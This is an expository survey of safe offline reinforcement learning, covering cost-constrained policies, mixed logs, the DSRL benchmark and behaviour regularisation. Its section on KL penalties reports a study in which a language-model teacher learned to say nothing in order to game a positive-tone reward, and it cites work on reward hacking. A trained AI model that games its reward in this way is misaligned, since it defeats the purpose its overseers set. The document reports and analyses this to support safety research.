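# Safe offline reinforcement learning from logs that mix safe and unsafe behaviour

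## Learning a policy from a fixed log under a safety limit

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the action served the task. It learns a policy, a rule that gives every state a probability distribution over actions. In safe offline reinforcement learning, the agent cannot experiment and must learn from a fixed log of past behaviour. Each step also has a cost, a number that counts safety violations, and the total cost must stay under a limit.

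The reasons for learning from a log instead of by experiment are practical. A robot cannot crash thousands of times to learn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a medical system cannot try arbitrary treatments, and a network controller cannot overload a working backbone to find better routes. Records of past operation often exist already, but a policy learned from them may favour actions they hardly cover, and no new trial will expose the mistake before deployment.

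### The formal problem

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build it from an ordinary decision process and a constraint. The ordinary part consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that shrinks later rewards. The constraint adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, which is never negative, and a cost limit, written here as $\kappa$. One run from start to finish is a trajectory. A policy $\pi$ then has an expected total reward and an expected total cost,

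$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

and the task is to

$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le \kappa .$$

Wachi and colleagues note that this formulation is appealing partly because cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so the same tools can estimate both.

A learner with access to the environment can, in principle, easily check the constraint by running the policy many times and adding up the costs, but an offline learner cannot. *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Zhan and Zhu, 2021) assumes only a set of recorded transitions, each holding a state, an action, the next state, a reward and a cost. The transition function is unknown, as are the policies that produced the log, some of which may have broken the limit.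 Xu and colleagues represent those policies as a single behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$, where $\pi_\beta(a \mid s)$ is the share of the log's visits to state $s$ in which action $a$ followed. A robot with continuous sensor readings almost never visits exactly the same state twice, so in practice a neural network has to estimate this share instead of counting.

Most offline formulations also require $D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le \epsilon$, where $D$ measures how far the learned policy departs from the behaviour policy. Reward, safety and closeness to the log then conflict with one another. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) still uses this form for the standard expected-cost problem.

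### Why logs mix safe and unsafe behaviour

A large log usually records behaviour from several sources. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists expert demonstrations, records from production controllers, human decisions of uneven quality and random behaviour as typical contents. Xu and colleagues give the example of driving data that include high-speed collisions. A delivery fleet's records would include trips by both patient and impatient drivers, and even the patient drivers sometimes take risks.

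*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) follows the common convention of calling a trajectory unsafe when its total cost exceeds the limit. A trajectory with a total cost of 15 is unsafe under a limit of 10 but safe under a limit of 20, so the same log can be mostly safe for one user and mostly unsafe for another with a lower limit. A mixed dataset contains both safe and unsafe trajectories under the chosen limit.

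A cost-reward plot is the simplest way to see how a log mixes safe and unsafe behaviour. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses such plots to characterise its data. Each trajectory is one point, with its total cost on the horizontal axis and its total reward on the vertical axis. A vertical line at the cost limit separates safe trajectories from unsafe ones. The upper edge of the points matters most, because it shows the best reward achieved at each level of cost. If that edge keeps rising beyond the limit, some unsafe trajectories earned more reward than any safe one, and a policy trained only to maximise reward may learn to imitate them.

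Liu and colleagues tested how much this shape matters by removing trajectories from their logs. In one version they removed the high-reward trajectories from the low-cost half of the plot, so that high reward appeared only alongside high cost. In the other they removed the high-reward trajectories from the high-cost half. On a set of simple robot tasks, methods trained on the first, "tempting" version generally learned policies with high reward and high cost, while training on the second tended to lower the cost. The algorithms were the same in both cases, so a method's safety record depends on the log as well as the method.

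Suppose a robot drives a route with two legs. It can drive the first leg slowly (reward 1, cost 0) or fast (reward 4, cost 0), and it reaches the same junction either way. It can then drive the second leg carefully (reward 1, cost 0) or take a shortcut (reward 5, cost 1). Half of the logged trips are slow-then-careful, and the other half are fast-then-shortcut.

| Route | Total reward | Total cost | Share of the log |
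|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, then careful | 2 | 0 | half |
| Fast, then shortcut | 9 | 1 | half |
| Fast, then careful | 5 | 0 | none |
| Slow, then shortcut | 6 | 1 | none |

The cost-reward plot of this log has two points, one at cost 0 and reward 2, the other at cost 1 and reward 9. The log is tempting in the sense above. Yet it contains every action in the table, in the state where the robot would need it, and is missing only two of the combinations.

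### A limit on the average and a ban on any violation

The constraint $C(\pi) \le \kappa$ limits the average cost over trajectories. A policy that runs nine zero-cost episodes and then one with a cost of 100 has an average cost of 10, so it meets a limit of 10. In the two-leg example, a limit of 0.5 lets the robot take the shortcut on every second trip, whereas a ban on violations would rule out the shortcut entirely.

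Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, call these soft and hard constraints, and consider soft constraints unacceptable for safety-critical industrial use. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count constraints on individual states among the most common in real applications, such as driving and robot manipulation. Wachi and colleagues describe two intermediate versions. One requires the total cost to stay under the limit in every trajectory, with probability 1. The other requires the cost of each step to stay under a threshold that may change with time, as a speed limit changes along a road.

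An inequality in the same survey shows how much an average limit can say about individual episodes. If the cost is 1 for each unsafe step and 0 otherwise, then, leaving discounting aside,

$$\Pr(\text{at least one unsafe step}) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\text{number of unsafe steps}].$$

A limit of 0.05 on the average therefore guarantees that at most one episode in twenty contains a violation. A limit of 10 gives no such guarantee, because it only bounds the probability of a violation by 10, and a probability never exceeds 1. At a limit of 0, the two kinds of constraint are equivalent, because costs are never negative and so an average of zero means that no trajectory with positive probability contains a violation. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) poses the task in this form, with $C(\pi) = 0$.

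The problem is still hard when the limit is zero. Zheng and colleagues observe that a learned estimate of future cost has some error and is rarely exactly zero. A literal test for zero would therefore reject nearly every policy. In some states, a violation is also unavoidable, such as when a car is already too close to a wall to brake in time. A ban on violations only makes sense in feasible states, meaning those from which some policy can avoid every future violation.

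Keswani and colleagues aim for state-wise safety when training their policy, but they report the average cost of an episode because the standard benchmark uses that measure. They state that their figures do not show state-wise safety. Most published tables use "safe" in the weaker sense, based on average cost.

### Critics and behaviour cloning

Nearly all methods in this field use one or both of two tools. A critic is a learned function $Q(s,a)$ that estimates what will follow if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then keeps to its policy. The reward critic estimates future reward, the cost critic future cost. Xu and colleagues write the two training rules side by side:

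$$Q_r(s,a) = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q_r(s',a')\big], \qquad Q_c(s,a) = c + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi}\big[Q_c(s',a')\big].$$

For each logged transition, training adds the recorded reward (or cost) to the critic's discounted estimate for the next state and moves the critic towards that sum. Repeating these Bellman updates over the whole log carries information about late events back to early decisions. In the two-leg example, the cost critic learns that at the junction the shortcut has a cost of 1 and the careful option a cost of 0. Its estimate for driving fast on leg one then depends on what the policy does at the junction, not on what the logged drivers did there.

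This flexibility also introduces errors, because the next action $a'$ comes from the policy being trained and may be out-of-distribution, meaning that the log hardly contains it in that state. The critic's estimate for such an action is close to a guess. These errors matter more for cost than for reward. Liu and colleagues observe that small errors in a reward critic rarely do much harm in ordinary offline learning, whereas a cost critic that underestimates cost removes the penalty on dangerous behaviour, and one that overestimates it makes the policy overly cautious.

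Behaviour cloning trains the policy to give high probability to the logged action in each logged state, without using critics, rewards or costs. A policy cloned from the two-leg log takes the shortcut half the time, matching how often the shortcut appears in the log. Liu and colleagues run cloning both on the entire log and on the safe trajectories only, and both versions have become common baselines.

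### The DSRL benchmark, its scores and its protocols

Most experiments in the field use DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), a collection of logs that Liu and colleagues released in 2023. It holds more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 tasks in three simulators. Of the 21 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, 16 have a simple robot (Point or Car) perform one of four kinds of task (Goal, Button, Push or Circle) at one of two difficulty levels. In the other five, a simulated walker or swimmer must move while staying within a speed limit. Bullet-Safety-Gym supplies eight tasks with shorter episodes, in which a ball, car, drone or four-legged "ant" runs down a corridor or circles a track. Leaving the permitted area adds cost, as does speeding in the corridor. The remaining nine tasks come from the driving simulator MetaDrive and combine three levels of road difficulty with three of traffic.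 Collisions and leaving the road add cost.

The mixture in these logs is artificial. Liu and colleagues trained a range of safe reinforcement learning algorithms in the simulators, raising or lowering the cost limit during training, and pooled the trajectories. They then removed some trajectories from the crowded regions of the cost-reward plot. The resulting logs cover a wide range of safe and unsafe behaviour, probably wider than a company's own records, where one way of doing things tends to dominate.

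Two scores summarise a policy. Normalised reward places its total reward $R_\pi$ on the range seen in the task's data, and normalised cost divides its total cost $C_\pi$ by the limit:

$$\text{normalised reward} = \frac{R_\pi - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad \text{normalised cost} = \frac{C_\pi}{\kappa}.$$

A policy counts as safe when its normalised cost is at most 1. Normalised reward can fall below 0 or rise above 1, since a policy may do worse or better than anything in the data.

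These scores use undiscounted totals, but training usually discounts later costs, so the limit has to be converted. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual method, which assumes that cost arrives at a constant rate. Over $T$ steps, a limit of $\kappa$ on total cost becomes a training limit of $\kappa(1-\gamma^T)/\big(T(1-\gamma)\big)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 1,000 steps, a limit of 20 becomes about 2. Real costs come in bursts, so the conversion is approximate, and a policy that exactly meets its training limit can still exceed the limit in the test.

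A larger problem in comparing papers is that they use different safety limits. Liu and colleagues tested every method under three limits, 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators, and averaged the normalised scores. *Semi-gradient DICE* used the same limits in 2025. Zheng and colleagues wanted conditions closer to safety-critical use, so they chose a single limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere, and Keswani and colleagues follow them. Wang and Zhang use 10 on all 17 of their tasks. Haroon and Fleming report raw costs against budgets of 20 and 25.

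Figures from different protocols cannot be compared. On CarButton1, the Car robot's Button task at the first difficulty level, plain cloning of the whole log has a normalised cost of 1.38 in Liu and colleagues' results and 6.19 in Zheng and colleagues'. Cloning ignores the limit, so most of the gap comes from dividing the raw cost by different limits. Liu and colleagues average over limits of 20, 40 and 80, which multiplies the raw cost by about 0.029. Zheng and colleagues use a single limit of 10, which multiplies it by 0.1, or 3.4 times as much. That difference alone would turn 1.38 into 4.7. The rest presumably reflects differences between the separately trained clones, whose raw costs are roughly 47 and 62. Haroon and Fleming's clone of the same log has a raw cost of 43.41, which would be 1.7 when divided by their limit of 25.

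A policy can also exceed a limit and still count as safe under the averaged score. For example, a policy with a raw cost of 34 under all three Safety-Gymnasium limits scores 0.99 and passes, although it exceeds the strictest limit by 70 per cent.

Even a single table may mix results scored under different cost limits. Wang and Zhang use a limit of 10, and on the BallRun task they list a reward of 0.85 and a normalised cost of 13.67 for CPQ, Xu and colleagues' method. Zheng and colleagues had reported the same two numbers under a limit of 5, and the two papers' CPQ entries for BallCircle, CarCircle and DroneCircle also match to the second decimal. New runs scored against a different limit would be unlikely to reproduce all these numbers, so Wang and Zhang probably reused the earlier figures. If so, their table makes CPQ's normalised costs on these four tasks look twice as high as they should.

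## How staying close to logged behaviour limits violations

A policy learned offline can break its cost limit even when every entry in the log is correct, because the critics also make estimates for actions that are not in the log. Behaviour regularisation, meaning any penalty or constraint that keeps the learned policy close to the behaviour policy, mainly keeps those estimates from influencing training.

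### How a wrong estimate takes over a policy

Suppose that at the junction in the two-leg example the robot could also leave the road and cut across a field. The robot never did this in the logged trips. The critics are neural networks, so they still output a number for this action. Suppose they predict a reward of 8 and a cost of 0 for crossing the field, where there may in fact be a ditch. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, use the term extrapolation error for this kind of mistake, in which the critic gives an unrealistic value to a combination of state and action that is not in the data.

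Training selects for errors that make an action look better than it is, even if the errors are not favourable on average. If the estimates for ten unlogged actions are wrong at random, some too high and some too low, a policy trained to maximise the estimate will settle on the action whose estimate is most inflated.

Bellman updates then carry the error backwards. The estimate for driving fast on the first leg is the logged reward of 4 plus the best estimate at the junction. With the off-road route scored at 8, that makes 12 (leaving discounting aside), although no logged trip earned more than 9. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, describe the process with an inequality. Let $\zeta_k$ be the total error of the critic after $k$ rounds of updates and $\delta_k$ the new error that round $k$ introduces. Then

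$$\zeta_k(s,a) \;\le\; \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big].$$

If every round adds an error of up to $\delta$, the total can grow to $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\delta$ when $\gamma = 0.99$.

A robot that could experiment would try the field, end up in the ditch and use the result to correct its overestimate. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even help an online learner, since they lead it to explore places it knows little about. An offline learner can't test its overestimates this way, so they remain uncorrected.

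Their experiments show how severe this can be. They trained DDPG, a standard algorithm with a critic and a separate policy network, to control a simulated one-legged robot. In one test, two agents learned at the same time from the same data, but only one chose the actions that produced it. The other agent did much worse in every trial. In another test, the data came from an expert, and the agent soon drifted to actions the expert never took while its value estimates diverged.

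More data of the same kind does not help. Kumar and colleagues trained on expert data for a running robot and found that, however many samples they used, returns were negative while value estimates were enormous and positive. *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) points out that giving some samples more weight does not help either, because no weight can add an action that is missing from the data.

### Why underestimated costs do more harm

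A policy trained to keep cost down moves towards the actions whose cost the critic most underestimates. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* that this happens even when the critic's errors average out to zero, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to lie below the true minimum. Keswani and colleagues report the same problem for a hazard critic, a learned estimate of the worst future violation that follows an action. Minimising this estimate over all possible actions, including unlogged ones, underestimates the hazard.

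Guo and colleagues observe that reward estimates only have to rank actions correctly. If a reward critic overestimates every action in a state by 3, the best action still ranks first. Cost estimates also have to be right in absolute terms, because the policy's total cost is compared with a fixed limit. If a cost critic underestimates total cost by 3, a policy with a true cost of 12 gets an estimate of 9 and appears to meet a limit of 10.

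The usual way of enforcing the limit makes this problem worse. Many methods maximise $Q_r - \lambda Q_c$, where the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is a weight on cost that rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when it does not. If the critic estimates the cost of driving off-road as 0, the penalty is 0 for every $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ then penalises the shortcut, whose cost the critic has learned, and makes driving off-road relatively more attractive. An offline learner also has to use the same critic to check whether the policy exceeds the limit, so $\lambda$ may not rise at all.

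Guo and colleagues train several cost critics and test safety against the mean of their estimates plus a multiple of the standard deviation. The estimates often differ for actions missing from the log, which raises the estimated cost of those actions. This helps only if the estimates differ, and networks trained on the same log can all be wrong in the same direction.

### Ways of holding a policy to the log

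Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019), in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, put many of the early methods into one form. In each logged state, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] - \alpha\, D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\, \pi_\beta(\cdot\mid s)\big),$$

where $D$ again measures departure from the behaviour policy, and a larger $\alpha$ holds the learned policy closer to it. The most common choice for $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

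$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}.$$

The KL divergence from the learned policy $\pi$ to the behaviour policy $\pi_\beta$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$, is infinite if $\pi$ ever takes an action that $\pi_\beta$ never takes. Computing it usually requires a model of $\pi_\beta$, which most methods train to imitate the logged actions. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) instead needs only a sample of actions from each policy. It measures how similar the actions are within each sample and subtracts how similar they are across the two.

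In what Wu and colleagues call policy regularisation, the penalty for departing from the log affects only the choice of action. With a value penalty, the critic's training target includes it too, which lowers the estimated value of actions that lead to states where the policy would later have to depart from the log.

TD3+BC, a method from 2021, uses a simpler penalty: the squared distance between the policy's action and the logged one. Keswani and colleagues show how this limits the departure. Minimising $\|\hat a - a\|^2 - w\,Q_r(s,\hat a)$ over the new action $\hat a$, where $a$ is the logged action and $w$ a weight, gives

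$$\hat a - a = \tfrac{w}{2}\,\nabla_{\hat a} Q_r(s,\hat a).$$

If the critic's estimate changes by at most $L$ per unit of action, the training target lies within $wL/2$ of the logged action, however much the critic overestimates actions further away. This guarantee covers only the training target, not the actions the trained network produces in use.

*TD3 with Reverse KL Regularizer for Offline Reinforcement Learning from Mixed Datasets* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a weakness of squared distance on mixed logs. Suppose half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left, with the steering at −1, and half on the right, at +1. The action with the smallest average squared distance from both is 0, which steers straight into the obstacle. Minimising the KL divergence from the policy to the log, as written above, avoids this because it tends to settle the policy on one of the two groups.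 Minimising the divergence in the opposite direction, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\beta\,\|\,\pi)$, tends to spread a simple policy over both groups and the gap between them. The method also varies the weight by state, holding the policy closer to the log where logged actions differ little, since the data there contain little information about alternatives.

Other methods use a generative model, a network trained to produce new samples that resemble its data. BCQ, by Fujimoto and colleagues, trains one to propose actions like those logged in the current state, adjusts each proposal slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value. Guo and colleagues train a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plausible action in many small steps. They use it only during training, as the reference for a KL penalty on a simpler, faster policy.

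A proposal model's rare mistakes matter more when it samples many proposals for each decision. If it proposes the off-road route once in a thousand samples, the chance that at least one of 100 proposals is off-road is $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 10%. A reward critic that gives this route the highest score, 8, will select it whenever it is proposed.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids asking the critic about unlogged actions in the first place. As Keswani and colleagues describe it, a second network $V(s)$ learns a value towards the upper end of the critic's estimates for the logged actions in a state. Its loss, with $u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, is

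$$L(u) = \big|\omega - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2, \qquad 0.5 < \omega < 1,$$

so falling short of a good action costs more than exceeding a poor one. At the junction, the two logged actions have rewards of 1 and 5. With $\omega = 0.5$ the loss would give their average, 3. With $\omega = 0.9$ it gives 4.6, and as $\omega$ approaches 1 it approaches 5. The critic's training target is then $r + \gamma V(s')$, in which the off-road score of 8 never appears. For hazards, Keswani and colleagues reverse the asymmetry and estimate a value near the lowest among the logged actions.

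Wu and colleagues compared several of these choices on four simulated robots, with five noisy datasets for each, and found that simple versions often did as well as elaborate ones. Kumar and colleagues' method, BEAR, sets a threshold on the MMD and adjusts $\alpha$ to meet it. In Wu and colleagues' runs, $\alpha$ kept rising, which suggests that the policy almost never met the threshold and BEAR in effect applied a strong penalty. Keeping $\alpha$ fixed worked slightly better than adjusting it.

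### Matching frequencies or staying among logged actions

These methods differ in what they count as close. A density constraint asks the policy to match how often logged actions occur, while a support constraint asks only that it choose among actions that do occur. Kumar and colleagues define the second kind through a threshold $\epsilon$:

$$\Pi_\epsilon = \{\pi : \pi(a\mid s) = 0 \text{ whenever } \pi_\beta(a\mid s) < \epsilon\}.$$

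One objection to density constraints is that they would force a policy learned from a log of nearly random behaviour to act nearly at random, even if the data showed clearly which actions were good.

If a policy always chooses one action in a given state, its KL divergence from $\pi_\beta$ there is $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is that action's share of the log in that state. Always driving carefully on leg two gives a divergence of $\ln 2$, about 0.7, because half the logged trips did so. If only one trip in a hundred had been careful, the divergence would be 4.6. A support constraint with a threshold below 0.01 would allow careful driving without penalty in both cases. KL therefore acts as both a support constraint and a density constraint, because it rules out actions with no probability under $\pi_\beta$ and heavily penalises rare ones.

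Loosening the constraint can also make the learned policy worse. Kumar and colleagues bound the gap between the learned policy and the best possible one by the sum of two terms. The first is the critic's error multiplied by a coefficient that grows as the allowed policies reach states the log seldom visits. The second is the reward lost because the best policy may lie outside the allowed set. They illustrate the trade-off in a small grid world, where the data come from a policy that heads for the wrong corner with a little random exploration. With no constraint, errors from rarely visited squares spread throughout the grid. Evaluating only the logged policy kept most errors down but gave a poor route to the goal, while an intermediate constraint largely avoided both problems.

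### The exponential-weight solution

With a KL penalty, the best policy in each state has an exact formula. Take the critics as fixed, and choose the probabilities $\pi(a)$ that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\big[Q_r(s,a) - \lambda Q_c(s,a)\big] - \alpha \sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)}$$

while adding up to 1. Give that last condition its own multiplier $\nu$ and set the derivative with respect to each $\pi(a)$ to zero:

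$$Q_r(s,a) - \lambda Q_c(s,a) - \alpha\left(\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_\beta(a\mid s)} + 1\right) - \nu = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(a)$, and collecting everything that is the same for all actions into one constant, gives

$$\pi(a\mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q_r(s,a) - \lambda Q_c(s,a)}{\alpha}\right).$$

The policy multiplies each action's logged frequency by a factor that grows with estimated reward and shrinks with estimated cost. *FOSP* (2024) derives the version without a cost term. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) reaches the same form with a value penalty and relies on closeness to the behaviour policy for safety.

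We can use the formula to calculate how much damage the off-road error can do. A perfect model of the log would give the off-road route probability 0, so the policy could never take it. A neural network trained on the log usually gives every route at least a small probability. Suppose it gives the off-road route 0.001 and splits the rest evenly between the careful route and the shortcut. Suppose also that the policy takes the careful route nine times as often as the shortcut, which requires $\lambda = 4 + \alpha\ln 9$.

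| Choice at the junction | Model's probability | Estimated reward | Estimated cost | Policy, α = 1 | Policy, α = 3 | Policy, exact support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.4995 | 1 | 0 | 30% | 88% | 90% |
| Shortcut | 0.4995 | 5 | 1 | 3% | 10% | 10% |
| Off-road | 0.001 | 8 | 0 | 66% | 2% | 0% |

With $\alpha = 1$, the off-road route's reward advantage of 7 over the careful route multiplies its odds by $e^7$, or about 1,100, which more than offsets its tiny starting probability. With $\alpha = 3$, the factor is about 10, and the error has little effect.

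If driving off-road really costs 1, the policy with $\alpha = 1$ has an average cost of 0.70 on this leg, while its critic estimates 0.03. Most of the excess cost comes from the critic's error in estimating cost. If the critic had estimated a cost of 1 and still estimated a reward of 8, the policy would drive off-road only 0.4% of the time. Raising $\lambda$ without limit stops the policy from taking the shortcut, but it still drives off-road 69% of the time.

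Staying close to the log also lowers reward. If the field were dry and level, the policy with $\alpha = 3$ would almost always pass up a safe route worth 8 for one worth 1, because nothing in the log distinguishes the two cases. A larger $\alpha$ also pulls the policy back towards the log's even split between careful trips and shortcuts, so $\lambda$ must rise from 6.2 to 10.6 to keep the same balance.

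*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) proves that a KL penalty can be enough to learn a near-optimal policy without deliberately lowering the value estimates of rare actions. The proof covers problems with finitely many states and actions, and the data required grow with $e^{\eta H(H+1)}$, where $H$ is the number of steps and a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty. For ten steps, that factor is about 60,000 at $\eta = 0.1$ and about $6 \times 10^{47}$ at $\eta = 1$.

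### When the reference is only an imitation

The leak in the example is a small case of a general problem that Cohen, Bengio and colleagues study in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024). Developers commonly train language models to earn reward under a KL penalty that keeps them near a base model, which imitates human text. The penalty does not guarantee that the trained model stays near the people it imitates, which is the aim. In the paper's simple counterexample, a trusted policy never takes some action, while an imitator and a learned policy both take it with the same small probability. The learned policy's KL divergence is 0 from the imitator but infinite from the trusted policy.

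Their main theorem concerns situations the imitator has never seen. An ideal Bayesian imitator gives weight to every hypothesis that fits the data, including the hypothesis that the demonstrator behaves as usual until some new event and then does something quite different. If the new behaviour has a short description, this hypothesis gets a fair amount of weight. A learner can then switch to that behaviour after the event, with a KL divergence from the imitator that depends on how simple the event and the goal are. More training data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring.

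Cohen and colleagues tested part of this on a language model, Mixtral. The trained model played a teacher and earned reward when the student, played by Mixtral itself, replied in a positive tone. The teacher's KL divergence from Mixtral over a whole transcript could be at most 10 or 20 nats. The teacher learned to say nothing, because the student's empty replies counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself was likely to continue with silence. A separate language model preferred the original teacher to the trained one in 85% of comparisons at 10 nats and 89% at 20.

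A policy that diverges from the base model by 10 nats can always show a behaviour that the base model shows about once in 22,000 cases. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations contains a teacher who behaves this way, so the policy probably diverged more from real people than from the base model that imitates them. The evidence comes from a few runs on one artificial task, and the theorem concerns an idealised imitator that no computer can run.

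They conclude that developers should watch the total KL rather than the average per step. The same applies to a robot. If the model gives an off-road route probability 0.001, always choosing that route at one decision adds $\ln 1000$, or about 6.9 nats, to the total KL. An average limit of 0.01 nats per decision allows 10 nats over 1,000 decisions, which is enough for the robot to go off-road once with certainty.

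As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator gives it. If one plausible model gives driving off-road zero probability, so does the imitator. When the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, any policy within a given KL divergence of the imitator is also within that divergence of the demonstrator. The drawback is that the imitator's probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the system must then decline to act or ask a person for help. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute such an imitator, so they could not test it.

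Later work on learning from flawed rewards has found related limits. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a weaker penalty lets a policy exploit errors in the reward, and that the approach needs a good reference policy or a good reward estimate to get close to the best result. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tests whether any penalty weight could favour a truly better policy over both a safe starting policy and one that exploits the flawed reward. It measures closeness by the states and actions a policy visits, and covers ten training runs in each of four small grid worlds. For one type of policy, a suitable weight existed in every run of one world and in no run of the other three. For another type, the share of runs with a suitable weight ranged from 0 to 60% across the worlds. Neither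 paper tests Cohen and colleagues' theorem, but the grid-world results show that a penalty strong enough to block an exploit can also block a real improvement.

### How much closeness guarantees about cost

Staying close to the log does bound a policy's true cost, even if the critics are wrong. The starting point is the performance difference lemma, which Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Soft Behavior Regularization*, also use. It expresses the gap between two policies through the states one of them visits and the actions on which they differ. For cost, it gives

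$$C(\pi_\beta) - C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\beta}}\Big[\sum_a \big(\pi_\beta(a\mid s) - \pi(a\mid s)\big)\,Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)\Big].$$

Here $d^\beta$ is the discounted distribution of states that the behaviour policy visits, and $Q_c^\pi$ is the true future cost under the learned policy, not a critic's estimate. If the cost of each step is at most $C_{\max}$, then $Q_c^\pi$ lies between 0 and $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.

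The total variation distance, $D_{\mathrm{TV}} = \tfrac12\sum_a|\pi(a\mid s) - \pi_\beta(a\mid s)|$, is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one policy into the other. At worst, all of it moves from the cheapest action to the most expensive, so the sum inside the brackets is at most $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ times $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Therefore

$$C(\pi) \;\le\; C(\pi_\beta) + \frac{C_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\beta}}\big[D_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\pi_\beta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big].$$

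One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ accounts for the steps on which the policies may differ, and the other accounts for the cost that may follow each difference. Guo and colleagues prove a looser version in terms of KL divergence. Pinsker's inequality, $D_{\mathrm{TV}} \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, relates total variation distance to KL divergence.

At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $C_{\max} = 1$, the bound multiplies the distance by 10,000. A distance of 0.01 therefore allows an increase of 100, which is the highest discounted cost any policy could have, so the bound rules nothing out. After the discount conversion, a benchmark limit of 20 over 1,000 steps becomes about 2 in training. To keep the allowed increase below 2, the distance must be under 0.0002, which means fewer than one changed action in 5,000.

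The bound is only moderately pessimistic. Suppose the behaviour policy always stays on a safe road, while the learned policy leaves it with probability 0.01 at each step and then incurs a cost of 1 at every later step. The learned policy's discounted cost is about 50, half the bound.

The same example shows why total variation is a poor training constraint, although it is convenient in proofs. A limit of 0.01 would permit this policy even if the log contained no departures from the road. In that case, a limit on KL divergence from the exact behaviour policy would forbid leaving the road altogether. Cohen and colleagues prove that a total variation constraint raises the probability only of actions that look optimal, even when the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

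The bound is also relative to how safe the logged behaviour is. Guo and colleagues take it to mean that a policy near the behaviour policy is at least as safe, but strictly it may be less safe, by up to the second term. If $C(\pi_\beta)$ exceeds the limit, even a perfect copy of the behaviour policy is unsafe.

### The "survival instinct" and its condition

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that staying within the log can sometimes produce safe behaviour without any cost signal. They trained offline algorithms on a simulated one-legged robot after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or their negatives. Many of the resulting policies still moved well, often better than the behaviour policy, and stayed upright for longer.

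Li and colleagues' explanation has two parts. First, many offline algorithms are pessimistic, so they give low value to any action that might lead outside the data. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves its own constrained problem, in which every state-action pair missing from the log has a cost of 1 and the cost limit is 0. Second, recording stopped when the robot fell, so an algorithm could stay within the log for a long time only by keeping the robot upright. Plain cloning does not account for where actions lead, so it can copy an action that is common in the log but leads to a point where the recordings end.

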